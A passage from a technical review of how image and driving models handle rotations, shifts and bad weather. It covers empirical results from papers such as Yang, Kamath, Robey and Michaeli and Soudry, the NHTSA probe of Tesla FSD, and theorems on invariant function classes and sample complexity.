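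Yang and colleagues tested three such networks. The group-equivariant one, trained without rotated images, scored 93.4% on unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 16.9% under grid search. On SVHN, the three networks scored between 13% and 37% under grid search. The group-equivariant network scored low under grid search on CIFAR-10 because its exact, built-in invariance to quarter turns, mirror images and shifts covers few of the changes in the test and doesn't help much with a turn of 20°.

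The group-equivariant design helps, since the network reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10 when trained with random rotations, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary network trained on random changes. But adding the KL penalty to the ordinary network's training raised its score to 73.5%, and on SVHN this network scored 90.7%, compared with 84.9% for the best of the three special designs. The penalty also works for any change that can be simulated, whereas a built-in symmetry has to be worked out for each kind of change. Yang and colleagues left combining the two for later work.

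They also trained one network to estimate the shift and rotation, so that these could be undone before a second network classified the image. This scored about 84% on CIFAR-10 at best, higher than any penalty. However, the software subtracted the estimate from the true shift and rotation and applied the small remainder to the original image, which requires information that nobody has in practice. When it instead undid the estimated shift and rotation on the moved image, as a real system would have to, accuracy was at most 45%, because moving the image twice left too much of it black.

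### The trade-off with resistance to pixel noise

Training against pixel noise does not protect a network from rotation, so a designer may want to train for both, but this can be difficult. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) shows why with a simple model of rotations and shifts, in which one pixel reliably indicates the label and many others are each weakly correlated with it. An adversary who may change every pixel slightly can reverse all the weak correlations at once, so a classifier that resists noise must depend on the reliable pixel. But an adversary who may shift the image by up to 3 pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions, where it is hard to tell from the others, so a classifier that resists shifts must depend on the weakly correlated pixels.

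Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, proved a similar result for random rotations. In their model, the reliable pixel is right with probability p, and a classifier with a spatial accuracy of S (its accuracy on randomly rotated inputs) can have an accuracy under pixel noise of at most

1 − S·(1 − p)/p

This limit depends heavily on p. If S is 99% and p is 0.6, accuracy under noise cannot exceed 34%. If p is 0.9, the limit is 89%, so the two barely conflict. The theorem shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, but one has to measure how much they do in real images.

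Kamath and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. The noise in the table could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the rotations were random, up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Unchanged | Random rotation | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
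| Noise first, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotations first, then noise | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then both, gradually harder | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training a network to resist rotations and noise one after the other fails, because the network loses the robustness it learned first. Training for both together works but greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Kamath and colleagues' method widens the rotations and strengthens the noise in stages, each time the learning rate drops. It recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the network still scores well below the specialised networks on both tests.

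The conflict looks milder in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022), which required robustness only over a limited range of rotations and shifts, but tested it with a grid search instead of random changes. During training, each image received pixel noise, a rotation and shift, or both, chosen at random. The resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 49.5% under noise and 76.0% under the worst rotation and shift. Networks trained for only one of these scored 53.0% and 82.0% on their own tests, and close to zero or 18.5% on the other. Training for both lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on each test, compared with 8 points on noise and 21 on rotations in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the studies used different training methods, but it suggests that much of the conflict comes from requiring invariance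 to half turns, which few applications need.

Image classifiers still struggle when an adversary can rotate an image and then add noise to it. Rowe and colleagues' network scored 35.3% against this combination. They also prove that no linear classifier can do better than guessing against it in the simple model, though the proof does not extend to deep networks.

### Current vision transformers

Newer networks are still sensitive to shifts, though large models are less so. Most are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a list. When an image moves by one pixel, the content of every patch changes. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the output of leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 for about 40% of test images. These models turn an image into a list of numbers for other software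 to use, so the 40% measures how often those numbers changed significantly, not how often a label was wrong.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compares the ImageNet labels produced by two sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer, with those produced by versions redesigned to be unaffected by shifts. The test uses cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side of the image reappear on the other.

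| Model | Unchanged | Same label after a random shift | Correct under the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, redesigned | 70.5% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| XCiT-Small, redesigned | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% |

The larger of the two standard models loses 11 points to the worst shift. Engstrom and colleagues' convolutional ImageNet network had lost 16 points to shifts alone, falling from 76.0% to 60.4%. The losses are similar in size, but the tests use different ranges of shifts and handle image edges differently, so the difference between the losses does not measure progress.

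The redesign removes nearly all of the loss by correcting two faults. One is aliasing, which also affects convolutional networks. Suppose a layer produces the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the next layer keeps every second one, which gives 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the first layer produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the next layer gets 1, 1, 1 instead. The redesigned network smooths the values before dropping any.

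The other fault is in attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches. Michaeli and Soudry use a form in which the weights depend only on sums over all positions, such as

Σₙ Kᵢ(n)·Vⱼ(n)

where Kᵢ and Vⱼ are two of the network's internal signals and n runs over the positions. A cyclic shift moves both signals by the same amount, so it reorders the terms but leaves the sum unchanged. The output then moves with the image, and the last layers, which no longer use position, give the same label. The corrections make the network slower to run.

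Exact invariance again protects only against the changes it was designed for. An earlier method that Michaeli and Soudry tested gave the same label after every whole-pixel shift, but changed its label on 6% of images after a random half-pixel shift, even in the larger model. Cyclic shifts, which wrap pixels around the frame, don't happen in real cameras. Shifman and Weiss found that networks built to withstand them still failed on 11% of images when a realistic one-pixel shift brought new content in at the edge. Their own method reduced such failures in leading models to under 5%, but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

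### Vision-language models

There is less evidence on rotation for the newest systems, vision-language models that answer questions about images. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave such models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. They rotated photographs and sketches of objects by 90°, 180° or 270°, and written characters by 10° to 90°. The table shows how often the models answered yes when the correct answer was yes.

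| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 85.3% | 55.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8% | 73.2% | 14.5% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 55.1% | 13.6% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 78.6% | 5.3% |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1% | 37.0% | 26.9% |

The models rarely labelled two different objects or characters as the same, so most of their errors were failures to recognise a rotation. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar objects and do not really compare shapes, which fits the drop in performance from photographs to sketches. But familiarity cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse on handwritten English letters than on characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare.

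Recognising that an image has been changed is a different task from labelling it correctly. A model can label a tilted dog correctly without recognising the tilt, and Qiu and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether two images showed the same object. An earlier study, *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025), likewise reports that CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used models that match images with text, are poor at recognising simple changes such as rotation. That finding also doesn't show whether the models still label the changed images correctly.

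Qiu and colleagues' measurements of image encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers, bear more directly on labels. For written characters, the encoders' output stayed similar for rotations of up to 30° and changed more at larger angles, fastest in DINOv2. This is mildly reassuring about the range that Engstrom and colleagues tested. But it is an average, and the older networks also did much better on random rotations than on the worst ones. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 would keep the right label under the worst of 775 small shifts and rotations. Its near-perfect score on photographs turned by 90° or more makes a drop to 3% or 31% seem unlikely, but it could still fail at scattered angles.

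Training on rotated images may help these models too. The 2026 thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* reports that rotation made Google's Gemma-3 describe the same picture inconsistently, and that further training on rotated images fully corrected this. The claim of a full correction deserves caution, because the same kind of training left large gaps under worst-case search in every earlier network tested on photographs.

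## How does a change of weather affect a learned model?

Three numbers and a short formula are enough to shift and rotate an image, but nobody has a formula that turns a photograph of a street into one of the same street in snow. The result depends on details that the photograph does not contain, such as the position of the sun and the angle and size of the raindrops, which are mentioned in *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), an early test of steering software. Fog comes closest to having a formula, because physics describes how light fades with distance, but using it requires the distance to each object, which an ordinary photograph does not record.

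Real photographs of bad weather could replace the formula, but they are scarce for the worst conditions. They also rarely come in matching pairs, because a camera can't photograph the same street in snow and in sunshine at the same moment.

### A generator in place of the formula

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) replaces the formula with a neural network G(x, δ), called a model of natural variation. G takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, the nuisance setting, and returns the same scene in different weather. In the paper's experiments, δ held two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones, each between −1 and 1. Ideally, changing δ varies the snow in the image from a dusting to a blizzard.

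If Δ now stands for the permitted settings, the versions that G can make of one image are

{G(x, δ) : δ in Δ}

This perturbation set is specific to that image. The same notation also covers rotation, where δ is the angle, and pixel noise, where G(x, δ) = x + δ.

To train G, Robey and colleagues needed two collections of images, one in clear weather and one in snow. The collections needed no labels and did not have to show the same scenes. Suppose X is a random clear image and δ a random setting. Training adjusts G to minimise

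distance(distribution of G(X, δ), distribution of snowy images)

This condition is not enough by itself. A generator that ignored X and returned a random snowy photograph would satisfy it, but the label of X would no longer fit the output. The network's design therefore has to link the output to X. Robey and colleagues used an existing design called MUNIT. One part of it separates an image's content, such as which sign it shows, from its nuisance setting, such as the weather. Another part rebuilds an image from the two. Keeping the content and changing the setting gives many snowy versions of one clear picture. During training, another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and G learns to produce images that are harder to distinguish.

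### Training on generated weather

With G fixed, Robey and colleagues trained a classifier f̂ to do well in the worst weather that G can produce. They minimised the average of

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f̂(G(X, δ)), Y)

where ℓ is again the classification loss. This is worst-case training for rotations with the generator in place of the rotation formula. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so they tried three approximations, and in each they also kept the loss on the original image.

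The cheapest approximation draws δ at random. Worst-of-k training is the worst-of-10 method for rotations with k draws of δ, except that the draws compete by their total loss over a batch of images, so an individual image does not necessarily get its own worst weather. The last approximation takes gradient steps, repeating

δ ← Π(δ + α·∇ℓ(f̂(G(x, δ)), y))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π returns δ to the permitted range if a step moves it outside.

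To compare the three methods, suppose δ is a single number between 0 and 1 and the loss rises steadily with it. A random draw averages 0.5, the largest of ten draws averages 10/11 (about 0.91), and gradient steps reach 1 if there are enough of them. But if the loss has many separate peaks, as it does for rotations, gradient steps can stop at a low one. Robey and colleagues generally got better results from the two methods that draw at random, whereas gradient steps usually work best against pixel noise.

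One of their experiments tested whether a generator trained on mild weather helps a classifier in severe weather. It used CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images whose makers applied 12 difficult conditions at five levels of severity. They trained the generator on unlabelled images at level 2, then used it in worst-of-10 training of the classifier. They compared this classifier with one that had standard training but also had the advantage of labelled images at level 2.

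| Condition | Level 3, standard | Level 3, generator | Level 5, standard | Level 5, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 74.8% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 70.1% |

The generator helped at levels more severe than any in its training data. In snow, its advantage grew from 1.5 points at level 3 to almost 10 at level 5. In rain it stayed at about 8 points, and in haze it shrank a little.

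Results on ordinary photographs were much lower. On 50 classes of ImageNet, training with random draws raised accuracy from 20.9% to 31.1% in artificial snow and from 8.7% to 24.6% in artificial fog. AugMix, a method that mixes simple hand-coded image changes, did better in fog, at 29.1%. In snow it scored 1.1%, which is below the 2% expected from random guessing, so something probably went wrong with that comparison.

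### The 2026 traffic-sign study

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods more carefully in *From Snow to Rain*, training each five times from different random starting points. They trained on 19,610 clear CURE-TSR images showing 14 kinds of sign, and tested on 3,334 images at each level of snow and rain. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the classifier was small, with two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. The table shows average accuracy at the worst level, using a generator that had also learned from that level.

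| Training | Snow, level 5 | Rain, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | under 70% | 57.9% |
| Against pixel noise | under 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Generator, random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Generator, worst of 10 | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator, gradient steps | 75.8% | 62.8% |

In snow, the three generator-based methods were about equally accurate and clearly more accurate than the rest. In rain, random draws and worst-of-10 training gained less than two points over standard training. But when the generator had learned from mild rain (level 2) instead, accuracy in the worst rain rose to 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with gradient steps. In snow, by contrast, some methods were 2 to 3 points more accurate when the generator had learned from heavy snow. The study does not explain the difference. Perhaps heavy rain hides so much of a sign that the generator cannot learn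 to keep the sign intact, but nobody has tested this.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested the statistical significance of only one comparison, random draws against gradient steps. In snow, the difference in accuracy was 0.3 points and not significant (p = 0.65). In rain, with mild-rain training, it was 4.1 points and significant (p = 0.016), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 7.2 points. They ran four such tests, and the usual correction for four tests would require p below 0.0125, which the rain result just misses. They still conclude that random draws cause no significant drop in performance, which the rain result contradicts.

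They report no significance tests against standard training or between mild-rain and heavy-rain training. The 12-point gain from 57.9% to 70.2% is probably real, because it is large compared with the variation between runs implied by the confidence interval. The 1.3-point gain from random draws with heavy rain could easily be due to chance.

The study also measured calibration, which matters here because a classifier's probabilities are estimates of regression functions. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For example, if a network is on average 90% confident about a group of signs but classifies 60% of them correctly, the gap for that group is 30 points. At the worst snow level, the error was above 30 points with standard training and about 20 with the generator, so even the better networks gave badly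 wrong probabilities. The differences between random draws and gradient steps were not significant.

### Weather that the generator cannot produce

The method's main weakness is that it shows robustness only to weather that G can produce. If no setting δ produces an image of wet snow stuck to half of a sign, the maximum over δ doesn't cover that image, and a low training loss doesn't show how the model would handle it.

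In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a classifier with standard training scored 52.0% on snowy traffic signs. Training with random draws from a generator that had learned snow from the same collection raised the score to 74.5%. When the generator had learned snow from ImageNet photographs instead, the score rose to only 62.2%, less than half the gain.

Robey and colleagues also saved copies of a generator at several points in its training, from 10 steps to 4,000, and trained a classifier with each copy. This generator changed the contrast of house-number images. After 10 steps it produced random noise, and the classifier trained with that copy did about as well as one with standard training. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the generator improved. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a learned generator reflects natural conditions.

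Most of these tests are unlikely to reveal the weakness, because the snow used to train the generator and the snow in the test images came from the same collection, whose makers applied both in the same way. The good results at level 5 after training at level 2 show that robustness can extend to heavier snow of the same kind, but not that it extends to other kinds of snow.

### Steering, depth and distance

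The size of an error matters more for a steering angle than for a label, because a car can tolerate an error of half a degree but not one of ten. Tian and colleagues tested three steering models that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition. Each model predicted an angle of up to 25° in either direction from camera images. The researchers added rain and fog with Photoshop filters and counted an error when

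(correct angle − angle predicted in rain or fog)² > 5 × (mean squared error on the original images)

The correct angle came from a human label for the original picture, so the comparison is the same as in the adversarial loss. The models made 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. One model made 4,112 of the fog errors, and another made 650 of the rain errors, so the hardest weather depended on the model.

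Retraining one model on its original training data and two thirds of the altered images greatly reduced its error on the remaining third. The table gives the mean squared error, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°.

| Model | Original images | Images with fog | Images with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The same filters produced the training and test images, so this improvement is limited in the same way as one obtained with a learned generator. *DeepRoad* (2018) criticised the filters as unrealistic, noting that the rain was just a group of lines drawn over the picture. The paper used a learned generator to test steering models in snow and heavy rain, two years before Robey and colleagues used one for training.

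Later work still finds large errors. In *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024), a steering model's error in simulated heavy rain was more than twice its error in light rain. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined models that plan a car's path from sensor data, and found that artificial snow harmed their performance more on average than fog or a change of brightness. Adjusting the models while they were in use, which does not require simulating the weather beforehand, removed 58% of the extra path error in the worst fog but only 26% in snow. It removed 23% of the increase in collisions in that fog and 20% in snow.

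Object detection is also partly a regression problem, because detectors estimate the position of each object in the picture. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), four detectors lost 19% to 35% of their localisation score in rain and 16% to 24% in snow, but little or nothing in fog. Tian and colleagues' test found many errors in fog, but results from different datasets need not agree, because "fog" can mean anything from a light haze to almost no visibility.

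Some results are more encouraging for depth estimation, which predicts the distance to every point in a picture. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) compared models trained only on its own driving images with models trained on other data. At night and in rain, the models trained on its own images could produce a nearly uniform depth map, which is close to invariant to the input but useless for driving. The models trained on other data that predict actual distances scored almost the same in normal light, at night and in rain. Those scores may not be good, but their similarity suggests that weather need not add much error to a model with suitable training.

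Researchers disagree about whether that training should include artificial weather. *RobuSTereo* (2025) generates bad-weather images from a depth map of the original scene, which is meant to keep the distances fixed so that the correct answers don't change. *ER-LoRA* (2025) adapts large vision models using ordinary daytime images and no artificial weather, then tests them on real rain, fog and snow, including 510 snowy images. *Learning Depth from Past Selves* (2025) reports better results than an earlier weather-specific method on most measures in five of six datasets, which cover both artificial and real weather. *OpenDepth* (2026) starts from an image-editing model and claims the best results on every real bad-weather and night benchmark it used. These comparisons rank the methods against each other but don't measure how much accuracy the best one still loses in bad weather.

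### When the camera sees too little

Some weather removes the information that a prediction needs. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) studied recordings from cameras and laser sensors in bad weather. None of its 13 heavy-snow camera sequences showed a scene, according to its test of image contrast. No generator can train a model to see a road in such images, though other sensors may help. In fog, a model that forecast laser measurements from past laser data alone did worse than a forecast that repeated the last reading. A model that also used an ordinary and a thermal camera had an error 6.3 metres smaller.

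If the information is missing, the system should at least detect this and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver's supervision. Four cars using it had crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one had killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, and describes the problem as a failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately (NHTSA, 2026).

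According to the regulator's account in Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, and in many cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the crashes. The regulator must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but such an analysis does not establish a defect. The record also gives no crash rate, because it omits the distance the cars drove safely in similar conditions.

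## How is invariance to shifts and rotations written as a class of functions?

Shifts and rotations, unlike weather, have exact formulas, so we can define invariance to them precisely and work out which functions satisfy the definition. The strictest definition requires the output to stay the same under every rotation. A weaker one requires this only among images that occur in the data and are small rotations of each other. The weakest requires only that the derivative of the output with respect to the rotation angle is zero at angle zero.

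### Invariance under a group

A group is a collection of transformations that includes the transformation that does nothing, the reverse of each member, and the combined effect of any two members. All rotations about a point form a group, and so do all cyclic shifts of an image. Invariance under a group G means that f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in G, so f is constant on every orbit, which is the set of all inputs gx obtained from a single x.

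For rotations of the plane, let the input be a point x = (x₁, x₂) at distance r from the origin and at angle θ. A rotation by φ changes θ to θ + φ and leaves r unchanged, so the orbit of x is the circle of radius r. An invariant function has the same value everywhere on that circle, so it can depend only on r. Conversely, every function of r is invariant. The class therefore consists of exactly the functions of r, as Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) note in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. This reduces a problem with two inputs to a problem with one. The class includes x₁² + x₂², which equals r², but not x₁.

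Averaging over the group turns any function into an invariant one:

f̄(x) = average of f(gx) over all g in G

For rotations of the plane, the group average f̄ of a function f is its average around a circle, (1/2π)·∫ f(r, θ) dθ, over θ from 0 to 2π. For example, f = x₁² + x₁ equals r²·cos²θ + r·cos θ in polar coordinates. Around a circle, cos²θ averages ½ and cos θ averages 0, so f̄ = r²/2. Averaging requires a uniform distribution over the group, and one exists for finite groups, rotations and cyclic shifts, but not for shifts of an unbounded plane.

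Elesedy and Zaidi split any function into its average over each orbit, f̄, and a remainder that averages zero on each orbit. They prove that if the true regression function and the distribution of inputs are both invariant, replacing an estimator by its average lowers the mean squared error by the mean square of the remainder. For example, suppose the true regression function is r², the estimator is r² + 0.1 + 0.2·x₁, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Averaging over rotations removes the term 0.2·x₁, which lowers the error from 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to 0.01.

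The condition on the inputs matters for photographs, since most cameras are held upright. An estimator may be accurate on upright photographs and poor on upside-down ones, and averaging would then mix its poor predictions into its good ones. When f is invariant, however, averaging cannot increase the largest error over all inputs, because the error of the averaged estimator at x is the average of f(gx) − f̂(gx) over the group, which is at most the largest error of f̂.

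If the true function is invariant, so that f(x) = f(gx), the gap |f(x) − f̂(gx)| is the ordinary error of f̂ at gx. As long as the domain includes the rotated inputs, the adversarial sup-norm loss under rotations then equals the ordinary sup-norm loss for any estimator, invariant or not, and its ideal value is zero.

### How much data invariance saves

Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the saving for linear regression. They assume that the true function is linear and invariant, and that the d inputs are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. If we fit least squares to n examples, with n greater than d + 1, averaging the result lowers its expected squared error by

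σ²·m / (n − d − 1)

Here σ² is the noise variance and m is the number of dimensions that invariance removes from the space of linear functions. Suppose there are ten inputs and their order does not matter. An invariant linear function must give all ten the same weight, which leaves one free weight, so m = 9. If the function must instead ignore only the sign of the first input, that input must have zero weight, so m = 1. With n = 50 and σ² = 1, least squares has an expected error of 10/39, or 0.256, beyond the noise. Averaging reduces this error by 0.231 in the first case and by 0.026 in the second.

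For images, the closest theory concerns cyclic shifts. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. A standard kernel compares two images directly, while an invariant kernel averages the similarity over all shifts of one of them. If the true function is a shift-invariant polynomial of degree ℓ in d pixel values, the standard kernel needs many more than d^ℓ examples and the invariant kernel many more than d^(ℓ−1), so invariance reduces the number needed by a factor of d.

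Their simulations with d = 30 agreed with this. For polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, the error of the invariant kernel fell at sample sizes of order 1, d and d², while the standard kernel needed d, d² and d³. For the cubic polynomial, that is about 900 examples with the invariant kernel and 27,000 with the standard one.

The general saving is d^α, where α measures how much faster the space of all polynomials of a given degree grows with d than the space of invariant ones. For cyclic shifts in both directions α is 1, and for horizontal shifts of a square image it is ½. For a 28-by-28 image, these give savings of about 784 and 28, which are also the numbers of shifts in the two groups. But the saving does not always match the size of the group. When the input is a smooth signal described by d numbers and can be shifted by any fraction of its length, the group is infinite but the saving is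 still about d.

These results assume that d is large, α is at most 1, and the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere or over all patterns of +1 and −1. Real images are not spread this way. Mei and colleagues also tested MNIST digits after random cyclic shifts, and the invariant kernel reached the same error with far fewer examples. The reduction grew as they kept more fine detail in the images, then levelled off, because the finest detail varies little from one digit to another.

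Mei and colleagues also found that averaging a standard kernel estimator after fitting hardly improves it. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, the standard estimator learns the part of the true function up to degree ℓ and outputs almost nothing for the rest. What it has learned is already nearly invariant, so averaging has little to remove, which is consistent with Elesedy and Zaidi's result. Most of the error comes from the missing higher-degree part, which averaging can't supply. The invariant kernel learns one more degree from the same data.

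For kernel ridge regression and a finite group of shifts, training on every shifted copy of every example gives exactly the same estimator as using the invariant kernel, but it takes much more computation. With 1,000 images and 784 shifts, the table of similarities has 784,000 rows instead of 1,000. The image experiments trained neural networks on random copies, so this equality doesn't apply to them.

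Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, give a rate that covers both finite and continuous groups. Up to constants, the mean squared error of invariant kernel ridge regression is

(σ²·V / n)^(s/(s + D/2))

where s is the number of derivatives that the true function has (in a mean-square sense), and D and V are the dimension and volume of the space of orbits. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. A finite group leaves D unchanged and divides V by the number of its members, so with the four quarter turns, 1,000 examples are worth 4,000. A continuous group can also lower D, which improves the exponent.

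A sphere rotating about its axis satisfies the theorem's conditions, unlike the plane, which is unbounded. The sphere's orbits are circles of latitude, so an invariant function depends only on latitude, and D falls from 2 to 1. If s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 then takes about 316 times as many examples, compared with 1,000 times without invariance.

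For photographs, invariance would barely improve the exponent. Shifts and rotations involve three numbers, so invariance would lower the dimension by at most three out of about 268,000. The theorem also requires s to exceed D/2, which means about 134,000 derivatives. The exponent would improve usefully only if real photographs occupied a space of much lower dimension than their pixel count, which the theorem does not establish.

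Even for finite groups, the full gain from invariance may require a large sample. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), the gain is smaller than the size of the group when the sample is small and approaches it as the sample grows. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) studies functions that wide two-layer networks approximate well. It bounds how well such networks can fit random labels, a standard measure of how much data is needed to learn a class. Invariance does not change this bound, and a reduction that depends on the size of the group would require further assumptions about the inputs.

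Averaging an estimator over a group makes it invariant, but averaging over all orderings of 20 inputs would take more than 10¹⁸ evaluations, and the members of an infinite group cannot all be listed. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, instead draw a few random members of the group and restrict the estimator to functions that those members leave unchanged. With high probability, the result is invariant under the whole group, and the running time does not depend on the group's size. For rotations of the plane, one random angle is enough, because its multiples come arbitrarily close to every other angle. A continuous function that is unchanged by this rotation is therefore unchanged by all of them. The method assumes that drawing random members of the group is easy.

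Soleymani and colleagues can also learn which symmetries hold, if these form a sufficiently large part of a known finite group. Assuming a symmetry that does not hold causes an error that more data can't remove. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) uses a bound that Wang and colleagues first stated in 2023: the mean squared error of an invariant function is at least the average variance of the true function within an orbit. For example, if the truth is r² + x₁ and the inputs are standard normal, the variance around a circle is r²/2, which averages 1. Every rotation-invariant estimator therefore has a mean squared error of at least 1, and r² attains this minimum.

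### Transformation sets

Rotations of up to 30° do not form a group, since two rotations of 20° make one of 40°. If f must ignore each of them at every possible input, it must ignore all rotations, because any rotation can be built from small ones. This is a problem for digits, where it seems natural to require invariance only to small rotations because a half-turn can make a 6 into a 9. Six steps of 30° make a half-turn, and if no step may change the output, f must give the 6 and the 9 the same output.

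Yang and colleagues avoid this chain by considering only images that can occur in the data. A transformation set contains the images that can occur and are small shifts and rotations of each other. Suppose people write digits with a tilt of up to 15° either way. The 6s of one shape then fill the angles from −15° to 15°, and the 9s of the same shape fill the angles from 165° to 195°. If nobody writes a digit at the angles in between, no chain of images connects the two ranges, so an invariant function can have one value on the 6s and another on the 9s.

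Each image that can occur belongs to exactly one set, so the sets partition the inputs. The class of functions is

V = {f : f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ are in the same set}

It contains all the functions that are invariant under the whole group, and many more.

Yang and colleagues' formal definition allows only one set per orbit, which would put the 6s and 9s of one shape in the same set. The proofs require only that the sets do not overlap, so the proofs still hold if the orbit is split into two arcs.

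During training, an image's position in its set is unknown. If the set contains a 6 at every tilt from −15° to 15°, an image at one end must rotate by 30° to reach the other. A search that covers the whole set from any starting image must therefore allow rotations of up to 30° in either direction. Starting from 15°, this search covers −15° to 45°, which is more than the set contains, so the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the set.

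### Why worst-case training favours constant predictions

Write U(x) for the set that contains x. Yang and colleagues' first theorem concerns the worst-case loss

average of max over x′ in U(X) of ℓ(f(x′), Y)

It states that every function that minimises this loss belongs to V, provided that training can choose from all the functions in V.

Squared error gives the simplest version of the proof. Take one set U, and let m be the mean outcome of the images in it. An adversary can move an image anywhere in U, so for each outcome Y it can choose whichever of the function's predictions on U is furthest from Y. Its average gain is at least what it would get by always choosing the same prediction a, so the worst-case loss on U is at least

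average of (a − Y)² = variance of Y on U + (a − m)²

A function that always predicts m on U has a loss equal to the variance alone. If f makes any other prediction on U, replacing all its predictions there by m lowers the loss. The sets do not overlap, so we can do this for each set without affecting the others.

For example, suppose a set contains an upright and a tilted version of a sign, and Y is 1 with probability 0.9 for both. A function predicts 0.9 for the upright version and 0.7 for the tilted one. When Y is 1, the adversary chooses the tilted version, for a loss of 0.09. When Y is 0, it chooses the upright version, for a loss of 0.81. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.162. Predicting 0.9 for both versions reduces it to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

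The argument requires a single best constant for each set, a condition that Yang and colleagues do not state. Squared error meets this condition. Their networks, however, output raw scores that the software converts into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The raw scores can therefore vary within a set without affecting the loss, so the proof shows only that at least one minimiser is in V.

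The theorem also gives a reason for penalising changes in the output. For a function in V, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, because moving the image within its set does not change the output. If the penalty is zero only for functions in V, minimising the ordinary loss among functions with zero penalty also minimises the worst-case loss. In practice the penalty has a finite weight, so a trained network satisfies the condition only approximately.

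### When robustness costs no accuracy

Yang and colleagues' second theorem also assumes that the outcome has the same distribution at every position within a set. For example, an image tilted by 10° must be as likely to show a stop sign as the same image upright. Under this assumption, a function that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss.

For squared error, the true regression function minimises the ordinary loss. If the distribution of Y is the same throughout each set, its mean is also constant there, so the regression function belongs to V. On each set it equals m, the constant that minimises the worst-case loss.

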